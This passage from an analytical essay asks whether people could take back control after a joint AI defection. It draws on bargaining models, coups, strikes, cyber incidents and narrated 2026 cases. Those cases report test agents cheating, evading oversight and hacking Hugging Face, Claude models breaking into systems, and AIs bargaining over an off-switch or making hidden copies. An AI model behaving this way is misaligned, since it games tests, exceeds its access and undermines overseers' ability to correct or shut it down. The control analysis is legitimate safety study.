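The two sides may also disagree about p. Suppose war would destroy 20 of the 100, people think they have a 70% chance of winning, and the AI side thinks it has a 60% chance. At least one side must be wrong, but people expect to get 56 from fighting and the AI side expects 48. No split of 100 can give both sides what they expect, so they fight. If war would destroy 40, they would expect 42 and 36, so a deal would be possible. A high share of work could therefore prevent a war between two overconfident sides.

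Goldstein thinks people and AI systems would be unusually likely to disagree about their chances of winning a war against each other. Nobody has fought such a war before, and an AI system's score on a test of general knowledge doesn't show how likely it is to win. People also can't see how the systems arrive at their plans. Many people might assume that AI could never be more than an obedient tool, and so see no reason to bargain with it. Each side might also bluff, and a bluff works better when the other side knows little.

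Even if both sides agree about p, they might not be able to trust each other's promises. Suppose that they have 100 units to divide each year, and that a war would destroy 20 of those units every year and give the winner the rest. People have a 70% chance of winning this year but will have only a 30% chance from next year on. If they fight now, they can expect 56 units a year, or 560 over ten years. If they make peace, the AI side could give them all 100 this year, but from next year it could expect 56 a year by fighting, so it would have no reason to leave them more than 44. People would then get at most 100 + 9 × 44, or 496, over the ten years. They would do better to fight now, because the AI side can't bind itself to be generous once it is stronger. The AI side might foresee this and attack first.

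An off-switch raises the same problem. If the AI side agreed to one, people would be stronger in every later negotiation, and the AI side would have only their promise not to use it. If people agreed to remove it, they would have to rely on a promise from the AI side. Goldstein compares this to a dispute over high ground, where whoever gets the hill has an advantage in the next fight, so he expects compromise on an off-switch to be unusually difficult. Capping improvements in AI would make a bargain easier to keep, since neither side would expect the balance of power to change quickly.

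If a war started, humans and AI systems might also struggle to limit the damage. Human enemies can sometimes agree to spare each other's cities because each has cities to lose. AI systems might have no civilians or territory, and their data centres might be inside human cities. In Goldstein's numerical example, restraint is worthwhile for one side only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to show restraint too. Without familiar limits such as borders and protected civilians, both sides might lack that confidence, and an unlimited war would destroy far more than the AI's work.

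Taken together, the economic and bargaining models suggest that AI's share of the work helps determine how much output people would lose by attempting reversal, and therefore how likely success must be to justify trying. Suppose that a country's leaders value regaining control at two years' output, and that trying would mean a year of reduced output whether or not it worked. If losing AI would lower output by 19%, as in the worked example, they should try if their chance of success is better than about 10%. If it would lower output by 58%, they would need a chance of at least 29%. The models give little indication of whether the actual chance is 5% or 95%, because that depends on whether people can get to the circuit breakers and whether anything there can stop them.

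## Historical cases of strikes, mutinies and wars

People's chances of reversing a joint AI defection are easier to judge from real conflicts in which one side had the weapons and the other did the work. If AIs stop working, the government is like an employer facing a strike and has to find out how long the country can manage without them. But if AIs seize a country while they still need its people, the people can strike against them.

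### Berlin, March 1920

On 29 February 1920 the German defence minister, Gustav Noske, ordered two paramilitary brigades to disband. One had 5,000 to 6,000 men and was camped just outside Berlin. General Walther von Lüttwitz, who commanded the troops around the capital, refused to give it up, and on the night of 12 March it marched on the government quarter on his orders. Noske asked his senior commanders to defend the buildings. All but two refused to order soldiers to fire on other soldiers. The cabinet fled about ten minutes before the brigade arrived, and Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist civil servant, declared himself chancellor.

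No army unit resisted Kapp, and the commands in eastern Germany recognised his government. Before fleeing, the president and the Social Democratic ministers had called a general strike. It began in Berlin on 14 March and covered the country a day later. Up to 12 million people took part, about one German in five. Berlin lost its gas, water and electricity. Newspapers stopped, and army units in the city could communicate only by courier. Most civil servants refused to cooperate, and the central bank refused to release money to Kapp. He threatened strikers with execution, but they stayed out. The putsch collapsed on 17 March, and Lüttwitz resigned the next day after his own commanders deserted him.

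Historians usually credit Kapp's defeat to the strike and the civil servants, but he also had weaknesses that the strike didn't cause. Many commanders outside the east never declared for him, well-known conservatives turned down posts in his cabinet, and the centre-right parties offered an amnesty and new elections if he and Lüttwitz would go. Kapp needed officials and working cities because he wanted to govern Germany. AIs trying only to keep their data centres running could ignore a strike by tax collectors, but not one by power-station crews.

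In the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel region, workers used the strike to begin an armed uprising. Their force of 50,000 to 80,000 took over much of the region. The restored government sent more than 45,000 troops, including the other brigade that Noske had tried to disband. These troops did fire, and by 6 April they had put down the uprising and killed more than 1,000 rebels. The Ruhr's mines depended on their miners as much in April as in March, but now the army was willing to shoot and most of the country had gone back to work. The two outcomes suggest that a strike can defeat armed men who hesitate to use their weapons but is much weaker against those who don't.

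### Strikes that governments outlasted

Six years later, the British government survived a general strike after months of preparation. In July 1925 it had averted a strike by paying coal-mine owners a subsidy to keep up miners' wages, because, as the prime minister Stanley Baldwin said afterwards, "we were not ready". The subsidy delayed the strike by nine months, during which officials built up coal stocks and planned emergency transport, and a private organisation recruited volunteers whom the government later used.

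When the subsidy ended, the owners locked out 1.2 million miners who wouldn't accept lower pay. On 4 May 1926 the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, called out about 1.7 million other workers to support them, mainly in transport and heavy industry. Volunteers drove buses, lorries and some of the trains, and soldiers escorted food from the London docks. After nine days the union leaders called off the strike without winning anything for the miners. The miners held out alone, but hunger had driven most of them back to work by the end of November.

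Historians tend to credit the government's preparations and the union leaders' caution. The leaders wanted to win a wage dispute and feared a fight with the state, so they had told their members not to interfere with food supplies or health services. Defecting AIs might not make these exceptions.

The volunteers could also use the lorries and signal boxes the strikers had left behind, and many people could already drive or could learn quickly. In the country of twenty million, a volunteer who came to the port to drive a driverless lorry might find that it had no steering wheel. Even with plenty of drivers, the government would still need ordinary lorries. AI's physical control could therefore make the same loss of work much harder to bear.

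Air traffic control is a better test of skilled work, because a new controller needs years of training. On 3 August 1981 about 13,000 American controllers went on strike for higher pay, safer conditions and a shorter week. The strike was illegal because they were federal employees. President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return and then fired more than 11,000 of them. The strikers made up about 0.01% of the country's workers, but the airlines couldn't fly normally without them.

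The Federal Aviation Administration replaced its striking controllers with about 6,000 supervisors, non-strikers and military controllers, who kept air traffic control running. It also made airlines cancel roughly half their flights at the busiest airports during the first days. Most flights soon resumed, and the strike failed. The agency took nearly ten years to restore normal staffing, and the union counted 481 reported near misses in the first year.

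The government won because it still had some skilled people and needed fewer controllers once flights were cut by half. After a joint defection, a government might have neither advantage. If all of a hospital's pharmacy systems defected, none would be left to cover, and the hospital couldn't halve its patients' insulin while it trained new pharmacists. The controllers' strike suggests that a country should have skilled people in reserve before it needs them, even if they could run only part of the service.

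When Spain's air traffic controllers walked out on 3 December 2010, the government put the armed forces in charge of air traffic control. The next morning it declared a state of alert that placed the controllers under military law, and they were back at work within about a day. The government threatened to punish the controllers rather than replacing them, and the threat worked because people fear prison. A government could threaten to cut the power to a defecting AI, but doing so would also stop the work it wanted the AI to resume.

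### A few thousand people at the refineries

In September 2000 some British farmers and lorry drivers disrupted the whole country, though they did almost none of its work and had almost no weapons. They began picketing a refinery in Cheshire on 8 September to demand lower fuel duty, and the protest spread to other refineries and depots. At most a few thousand people took part. Within a week thousands of petrol stations had run dry, some supermarkets were rationing bread and milk, and hospitals were cancelling operations. The protesters began to go home on 14 September and gave the government sixty days to act. The government had refused to cut duty under pressure, but later announced a freeze and changed how it taxed lorries.

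Some tankers stayed put without being physically blocked, because many drivers sympathised with the pickets, others were afraid, and the oil companies were reluctant to send drivers past the pickets. Petrol stations depended on the small workforce that delivered fuel from the depots. In 2012 a union representing about 2,000 tanker drivers, who supplied 90% of Britain's petrol stations, warned that it might call a strike. It never did, but ministers advised people to prepare, which set off panic buying. If people expected AI systems to stop deliveries, they could likewise empty the shops before any deliveries stopped.

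These protests are strong evidence against measuring AI control by a simple percentage of work. The 1926 strike involved hundreds of times as many people as the fuel protests and lasted about two days longer, yet the government coped better with it. Part of the reason is that the government had spent nine months storing coal, while petrol stations hold only a few days' fuel. The government had also prepared a body of volunteers in 1926, but had no comparable group waiting to drive tankers in 2000.

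But a few thousand protesters couldn't have held the refineries against a government determined to remove them. In April 2026, protesters in Ireland blocked roads, fuel depots and a refinery over rising prices. The government offered a €505 million support package that included fuel tax cuts, while police and army recovery vehicles helped clear the roads. Most of the blockades were gone by the sixth day. Holding a chokepoint gives a group great power at first, but force determines how long the group can keep it. If defecting AIs shut down an unguarded fuel depot, people might only need to walk in and open the valves by hand, but if armed drones guarded the depot, the shutdown could cripple the region for months.

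### What soldiers expect of one another

Soldiers may decide a conflict by refusing to fight, even when no strike has weakened their own side. On 18 August 1991 senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, put President Mikhail Gorbachev under house arrest at his holiday home in Crimea. The next day they sent about 4,000 soldiers and 350 tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, opposed them from the parliament building, with a largely unarmed crowd outside. He called a general strike that relatively few workers joined, yet the coup was over by 21 August.

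*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) describes how Yeltsin's side defeated the 1991 Soviet coup attempt despite being much weaker. It spread the story that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting them in large numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their soldiers wouldn't obey, so they cancelled the attack on parliament at the last moment. Anyone who counted tanks on 18 August would have predicted the wrong winner, and counting workers would have helped little.

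The episode fits a general theory of coups. Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) covers 471 coup attempts from around the world between 1950 and 2000 and draws on 300 hours of interviews with participants. Singh prefers to see a coup as a coordination game, in which each person "has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first*). He compares this account with two others, in which a coup is a battle that the stronger side should win, or a kind of election that the more popular side should win.

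Suppose that two battalion commanders have to choose sides during the night and can't speak to each other. Both prefer the president to the rebels, so each values the outcome at 3 if both stay loyal and at 2 if both join the rebels. If they choose differently, their battalions will have to fight each other, which each values at −10. Let p be the probability one commander assigns to the other joining the rebels. Joining is then worth 2p − 10(1 − p) to him, and staying loyal is worth −10p + 3(1 − p). Joining is better if p is above 52%. A commander who supports the president may therefore help to overthrow him only because he thinks the other commander is slightly more likely than not to do the same.

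Singh found that coups tend to succeed when the plotters can make their victory look inevitable. This helps explain why plotters hurry to the radio station, and why generals succeed more often than junior officers, who have less influence over what the rest of the army believes. It also explains why coups usually kill few people. Officers told him they were reluctant to sacrifice their soldiers in a lost cause or to fire on comrades, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*.

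In that review, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz doubts that messages matter as much as Singh believes. In a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana, the plotters controlled the broadcasts and confused senior officers, but loyal mid-ranking officers then arrested the plotters. She thinks the case shows that loyalty mattered more than the message. Plotters in Turkey seized television stations in 2016 and also failed. The president, Recep Tayyip Erdogan, addressed the nation through an aide's phone, and angry crowds surrounded the tanks.

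Orbach accepts much of the theory but thinks that Singh chose his evidence too narrowly. Seven of the eight coup attempts that Singh studied closely took place in Ghana, and by starting in 1950 he left out several important European and Japanese attempts, including Kapp's. In February 1936 more than a thousand Japanese soldiers under junior officers occupied large parts of central Tokyo, and some undecided officers began to think the rebels would win. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down, and anyone who mattered had to abandon it. Orbach concludes that beliefs about who deserves obedience do matter. In the example of the two commanders, loyalty raises the threshold for treachery but does not remove it. A commander who valued a joint stand for the president at 8 instead of 3 would still betray him if he were at least 60% sure that his colleague would too.

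Kapp's defeat also counts against Singh's conclusion that mass civilian action is unlikely to stop a successful coup. Kapp held the capital and faced no military resistance, but he still lost. The strike may have worked partly by influencing the soldiers, since commanders who saw that Kapp couldn't keep basic services running had less reason to expect him to last. If so, work and force both affected the outcome, and no one can say how much each contributed.

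The same reasoning supports Forethought's claim that a fraction of an army might be enough for an AI-enabled coup, unless the machines intend to kill everyone. If the commander assigned a value of −20 to him and his colleague both surrendering to such machines, he would do better to resist no matter how likely his colleague was to surrender.

Singh's theory also applies to the AIs if each would defect only when it expected the others to, as Christiano supposed. A government could then stop a revolt from spreading by quickly shutting down the first few systems and letting the others know, much as Yeltsin's side discouraged the plotters with reports of desertion. Copies of a single model might be harder to discourage, because each could guess what the rest would do from what it would do itself.

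### What predicts the winner of a war

Wars between countries can last for years, unlike coups, which end in days and involve forces that often don't want to fight. A long war gives both sides time to convert their factories to making weapons, so political scientists have tried to predict the winners from each country's resources.

GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year, is the simplest measure of a country's power. A second measure, the Composite Index of National Capability, averages a country's share of the world's total population, urban population, soldiers, military spending, iron and steel production, and energy use. Beckley's *The Power of Nations* (2018) argues that both are misleading because they count a country's assets without subtracting its liabilities. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a discussion of his book on American power, explains that a country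 also has to police, protect and provide services for its people. A poor country with a large population may produce a great deal but have little left over for a war.

Beckley uses a third measure, GDP multiplied by GDP per head, as a rough guide to what a country has left over. Suppose a country of 100 million people produces 200 units and a country of 10 million produces 100. The larger country looks twice as strong by GDP, but it produces 2 units per million people while the smaller one produces 10. Multiplying gives 200 × 2 = 400 for the larger country and 100 × 10 = 1,000 for the smaller one, which now looks two and a half times as strong. This measure helps explain wars such as the one Britain fought against China from 1839 to 1842, which Britain won although China had the larger economy and far more people.

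Beckley compared his measure with GDP and the composite index on wars and lesser disputes involving great powers over about 200 years. His measure predicted the winners more often than either of the others. He also substituted it into other researchers' statistical studies, where it improved the fit of most of them. But none of the three measures would have predicted North Vietnam's victory over the United States and its South Vietnamese ally.

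*The War Ledger*, an earlier statistical study of wars, found that who wins depends on both the size of a government's resources and how well it can mobilise them. A rich country that can't raise taxes or recruit soldiers may lose to a poorer one that can. After a joint defection, a government whose tax records and payroll had stopped working might have the same problem even if its factories were intact.

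The political scientist Stephen Biddle objects more fundamentally to measuring strength by resources. In *Military Power* (2004) he argued that the usual measures predict victory little better than a coin toss, because so much depends on how armies use their forces. Since the First World War, he argued, troops have had to spread out, use cover and coordinate infantry with artillery to survive modern firepower. Iraq had hundreds of thousands of soldiers in and around Kuwait in 1991 and lost the ground war in 100 hours. Biddle attributes the scale of that defeat to both Iraqi mistakes and American technology that could exploit them. Beckley could reply that richer countries tend to train their armies better, so his measure captures some of this skill. But it couldn't capture the skill of AIs, since nobody has seen them plan a whole war, and wealth per head means little for a side with no people.

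### Short contests and long ones

In a short war, each side fights mainly with what it already has. Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940, too quickly for the combined economies of the British and French empires to make much difference. In December 1941 Japan had ten aircraft carriers and the United States had three in the Pacific, and Japan won most of its battles for about six months. Japan lost this early lead because the war lasted long enough for the United States to outbuild it. By 1944 the United States was building about 96,000 military aircraft a year and Japan about 28,000.

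A rough calculation shows how long an initial lead in weapons can last against faster production. Suppose one side starts with 100 weapons and makes 5 a month, while the other starts with 40 and makes 15. Ignoring losses, the first side stays ahead until the six-month mark, when both have 130. It should try to win before then, and the second side should try to avoid a decisive battle until then. Measuring coercive capacity on the first day favours the first side, while measuring production favours the second. Which measure is more useful depends on how long the war lasts.

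In the country of twenty million, people have nearly all the weapons at first, so they could expect to win a short fight if they could find and reach the AIs. But the AIs might hold the factories. If the AIs could keep the factories running, they would be the side making 15 weapons a month, and delay would help them. If the factories stopped after two months because of a breakdown that only human mechanics could fix, the AIs would be stuck at 70 weapons and would never catch up. The AIs' share of production before the defection would be the same in both cases.

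Beckley's measures are hard to apply here because national statistics usually count a country's factories on that country's side, whereas a joint defection could split one economy between two enemies. The AIs also wouldn't necessarily gain the productive capacity that people lost. If AIs that processed insurance claims defected, insurers would struggle, but the AIs would gain nothing to fight with. A useful estimate would list what each side could still produce after the split and subtract what it needed to keep going. Those needs would include food and medicine for people, and electricity, cooling and replacement parts for AIs.

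The length of a conflict doesn't fully predict whether work or force will decide it. The Kapp putsch lasted only five days, yet a strike did much to defeat it. The strike took effect quickly because people in Berlin couldn't store electricity at home. Dependence on work can therefore matter in a short conflict if the missing service is urgent and the side with the weapons can't or won't force anyone to restore it.

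### What strikers and soldiers need

Human strikers suffer from their own strike. Berlin's workers lost their own gas and water when they struck against Kapp, and the British miners eventually had to choose between lower wages and hunger. AIs don't need water, food or wages, so they could shut down a waterworks without suffering themselves. If a government tried to wait for them to give up, as Baldwin's did with the miners, its citizens could run out of food first. In 1926 the government outlasted the strikers by protecting its own supplies, but against AIs it would also have to cut off their electricity and spare parts.

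Soldiers have families among the public and often don't want to shoot at people like them, which limits what their commanders can order. This restraint sometimes fails. When the brigade that had seized Berlin for Kapp marched out of the city, bystanders jeered at it, and the soldiers opened fire with machine guns, killing twelve people. A drone has no relatives in the crowd, so the hesitation that saved Yeltsin's supporters would be missing unless the drone's developers had given it some reason to hold fire and that reason survived the defection. AI systems would also have no pensions to protect and would not share officers' worries about what other regiments were doing.

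People striking against AIs would have an advantage over the German workers who struck against Kapp in 1920. Kapp's soldiers could live for weeks on stored food, but some AI equipment might fail within hours of losing power or cooling. A small number of skilled people might therefore achieve what took 12 million German strikers, if the AIs had no one to replace them.

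## Cases in which people took back control from automated systems

Failures of automated systems resemble a joint AI defection in one way that human strikes don't, because people can't restore service by negotiating. In four large failures between 2015 and 2024, people took between a few hours and about ten days to restore the main service. Their speed depended mostly on whether they could reach the equipment and still knew how to do the work without it.

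### Four failures that didn't involve AI

On 23 December 2015, hackers broke into three Ukrainian electricity companies and took over the computers that controlled their substations. Some operators watched the hackers move the cursors on their screens and switch off the power, but couldn't stop them. About 225,000 customers lost electricity. The companies sent crews to the substations to close the circuit breakers by hand, and everyone had power again within about six hours. But more than two months later, the control centres still weren't fully working, and staff were running parts of the network manually.

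The hackers took control of dozens of substations but lost it the same evening because crews could switch the equipment to manual. A count of the machines under AI control should therefore separately count those that people can still operate by hand. People would be better placed to take back control in a country where AI ran 90% of the substations but crews could override it at all of them than in one where AI ran 30% and those had no manual controls.

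In June 2017, malware aimed at Ukraine spread to the network of Maersk, the Danish shipping company, and wiped tens of thousands of computers. Maersk's ships could still sail, but staff at its port terminals could no longer tell what was in each container or where it was going. Staff took bookings over WhatsApp and tracked containers on paper. The following January, its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said Maersk had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, a job he would have expected to take six months. He said volume had dropped by only 20% in the meantime. The attack cost Maersk up to $300 million.

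Besides hard work, rebuilding Maersk's network required a surviving copy of the records showing which users and computers belonged to it. The malware had destroyed every copy except one in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the local office's computer before the malware could reach it. Maersk could also buy new laptops and hire outside engineers because most other companies were unaffected.

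The Colonial Pipeline carries about 45% of the fuel used on the American East Coast. On 7 May 2021 criminals locked some of the company's office computers and demanded a ransom. The pumps and valves still worked, but the company shut the pipeline down. It said it wanted to stop the malware from spreading to the controls, and according to press reports it was also worried that it couldn't bill customers. Workers temporarily ran one smaller line manually, using fuel already in storage. The company restarted the main lines on the evening of 12 May, but panic buying had emptied many petrol stations, and at the worst point more than 16,000 had no fuel.

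Colonial's managers stopped a pipeline that could have kept running because they didn't trust its connection to the office work that had failed. A failure in a small amount of office work thus halted a great deal of physical work. An official could not have learned of this risk from AI's share of the machines. After a joint defection, people might likewise shut down machines that still obeyed them because they couldn't tell which ones were safe.

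On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. That was less than 1% of the world's Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals and emergency call centres. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines couldn't receive the correction over the network, so somebody had to restart each one in person. CrowdStrike said that about 97% of the affected systems were working again six days later.

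Delta Air Lines said it had to reset 40,000 servers manually. At fifteen minutes each, that would be 10,000 hours of work, which would take 500 technicians two ten-hour days and 50 technicians twenty. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed Delta's own systems, and Delta blamed CrowdStrike. Delta's main rivals had the same fault to fix but recovered much sooner, so the number of failed machines doesn't predict recovery time by itself.

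### How people lose manual skills

In all four cases, people could walk up to the equipment, and enough of them remembered another way to do the job. Ukraine's crews had worked breakers by hand before, and Maersk's staff knew what a shipping document should contain, but people can lose such skills long before they retire.

In 1998, Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined the results of 53 articles on skill decay. After more than a year without practice, performance had fallen by an average of 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who was average at the end of training would now score below about 92% of people who had just finished it. People kept physical skills better than mental ones.

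In an experiment reported in 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and gradually switched off the automation. The pilots could still handle the controls fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. By analogy, a grid crew might still be able to close breakers years after automation, even if nobody in the control room could work out which to close first.

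Doctors may lose skills within months of starting to use AI. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one growth that could turn into cancer in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall. The result still suggests that people can get worse at a job they do every day if AI usually helps them.

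Manual controls are of little use to people who can't use them in time. In June 2009 the autopilot of an Air France jet switched off over the Atlantic after ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The aircraft could still fly, but the crew let it stall, and it hit the ocean less than five minutes after they took over, killing all 228 people on board. Investigators listed several causes, including confusing warnings and the crew's lack of training in flying manually at high altitude. The Ukrainian crews had hours to restore power, but a hospital that lost its AI during an operation might have as little time as the pilots did.

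### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI systems got out of control at OpenAI during a test of hacking ability. The company had set tens of thousands of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, to work on the test. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Cotra was one of the three investigators.

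The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access on several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They had no robots or weapons and did almost none of the economy's work. The agents seized all the control they gained at Hugging Face, so no one could have foreseen it from the previous week's deployment figures.

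OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, and staff traced it to agents passing messages through an internal software store. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' heavy use of the store crashed it. Investigators then found that agents had gained administrator access to the store, and OpenAI took it offline. Tests restarted on a clean copy on 7 July, and the next day agents were exchanging messages again by a different method. The agents that found the new method came from a model that OpenAI says it had trained while the earlier message board existed, so wiping the board didn't remove anything the model might have learned from using it.

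Hugging Face found the attack before OpenAI did. It locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face didn't know at that point whose agent it was. OpenAI got in touch on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to investigate. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began and more than three weeks after the first alert, they found evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

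Hugging Face's staff removed the remaining agents on 13 July, but most of the attack had ended by then, and nobody knows exactly why. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents had stopped at the same moment, including the ones coordinating the attack. METR thinks that some outside process probably killed them, since they hadn't been discussing any shared time limit. OpenAI hadn't yet connected its agents with the attack, so this wasn't a deliberate response to it. Hugging Face's staff therefore faced far fewer agents than they would have two days earlier, and the attack is weaker evidence of people's ability to stop AI than its short duration suggests.

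Other agents stayed active inside OpenAI until 19 July. On that day, agents from a different model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Gruetzemacher's warning about dormant copies applies here, although the earlier agents left keys rather than copies of an AI. In the first hours of 20 July, staff deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. Staff also began rebuilding the affected machines from scratch. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down every job that used the family of models responsible, but it found one more version and shut that down on 29 July.

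For a time, OpenAI's staff shared control of their own systems with the agents. They took back control because they could still erase the machines that held the agents' accounts, and no agent could keep them away from those machines.

METR's investigators relied heavily on AI to work out what had happened. They had about 1,300 records of agents' activity, many of them extremely long, and say that the job would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. They didn't notice it lying, but they couldn't rule that out. This case is the best recent evidence that share of work matters for noticing a defection. If all the available AI had been on the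 agents' side, three people would have had little chance of understanding the records quickly.

### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

After the attack, OpenAI temporarily stopped using its most advanced models for research jobs that could run code or reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well. OpenAI described both pauses on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Some smaller experimental runs were still waiting on 1 September.

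OpenAI paused training a second time in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reported. It kept its most advanced models off the live internet during training and let them practise on stored web pages instead, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*.

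Anthropic found that its own Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The company had run the models without their usual safeguards against hacking, and an outside tester had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company responded by suspending outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own, and by pausing the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. By 31 August the tests and most of the training had resumed. Anthropic later admitted that its checks before release hadn't warned it of misbehaviour this serious.

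A few months earlier, Anthropic had said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. This high share of the work did not stop Anthropic from pausing the training, because the company still ran the computers and issued the accounts, and the models could not restart the training themselves.

The pauses also left most of the AI's work in place. Anthropic stopped some of the training that produces new models. It described closer monitoring of the agents its staff used, but didn't say that it had withdrawn them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that during its September pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments and repaired the flaws they found. Neither company had to manage without Claude or GPT writing code. The pauses are therefore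 good evidence that the companies could still stop particular activities, but almost no evidence about whether they could do without AI's work.

Using agents to test the defences would be dangerous if they had reason to hide what they found. METR and Redwood Research separately reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards on its released products, but METR and Redwood hadn't checked the fixes.

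Neither company has said how much its pauses cost. OpenAI wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. The monitoring needs that extra computing power for as long as it runs, whereas the pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI also said that the July incident hadn't affected the availability of its products, so it could keep selling them.

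Anthropic had made a larger sacrifice in April, when it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month after it began producing new ones faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than 10% of the tasks it was using. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentioned the reassigned engineers alongside the summer's pauses, but Anthropic dates the move to early April and says that most teams had met their targets by early summer. If the engineers spent two and a half months on this, it took about 30 person-years of work. Anthropic made these changes before any of the July incidents, which suggests that managers may accept a considerable sacrifice if it is temporary and their products keep running.

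A longer or wider stop would test their willingness much more, because customers would notice at once if existing models disappeared, whereas they hardly notice if a new one arrives two weeks late.

### Removing Claude from American military systems

The American military came closer to testing that kind of loss in 2026, when it tried to stop using an AI model it already relied on, Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously used only for foreign firms. President Trump gave the military six months to phase out Claude, as KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reported.

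A Pentagon memo dated 6 March gave military commanders 180 days, until 2 September, to remove Anthropic's AI technology. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reported that the order covered important systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Commanders could request exemptions only for critical work with no workable alternative. At the time, no other company had AI models running on the Pentagon's classified systems. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, said that removing Claude wasn't like deleting an email program, according to The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*.

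Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported that some staff had gone back to older tools such as Excel to search large sets of data, a job they had been giving to Claude. Programmers missed Claude's help with writing code. Joe Saunders, who runs a company that sells security software to the government, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. The Maven system, which the military uses to analyse intelligence and choose targets, contained many instructions and procedures that its makers had built with Claude.

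Other users resisted the order. Some delayed, and some prepared to go back to Claude because they expected the two sides to settle. The military went on using it in the war with Iran after the announcement. These users were unwilling to give Claude up, even when their own commanders told them to, because they depended on it, thought it was better than the alternatives and didn't want to lose it in the middle of a war. They weren't afraid of Claude, and it did nothing to stop them from leaving.

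On 11 September, nine days after the 180-day deadline, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the move was nearly complete for classified work. Later that month, Anthropic lost a court challenge to its supply-chain risk label (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). So the military needed about seven months, which was longer than the order allowed but much less than Saunders had predicted. Part of his estimate was for certification, which governments can speed up in an emergency if they accept more risk.

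The delay supports using work share as a measure, provided that the availability of substitutes is also considered. The defence manufacturer Lockheed Martin expected little disruption because it didn't depend on a single supplier of AI models for any of its work, while Maven's makers had more to rebuild. In economic terms, Lockheed had a higher elasticity of substitution between suppliers, whatever share of its work AI was doing.

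The Pentagon took seven months to replace Claude with other AI models, and Claude kept following instructions during that time. But if every supplier's models had defected on 6 March, the Pentagon would have had no replacement to move to and no Claude to use in the meantime. The outcome would then have depended on how long staff could have carried on with Excel, and what work they would have had to stop. Nobody has published an estimate of either.

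### Recovery without resistance

None of the systems in these cases held a building or a weapon against the people who ran it. The computers at Maersk and at CrowdStrike's customers were simply broken, and Claude continued to serve an organisation that was getting rid of it. Even the agents at Hugging Face, which had deceived people and broken into computers, did little to resist when they lost access. METR found that one agent mistook its lockout for a busy server and decided to wait. Another told the message board that its key no longer worked. They had been trying to pass a test, so they may have had little reason to prepare for people trying to stop them. An AI that expected people to try to remove it could have made hidden copies or threatened to destroy data.

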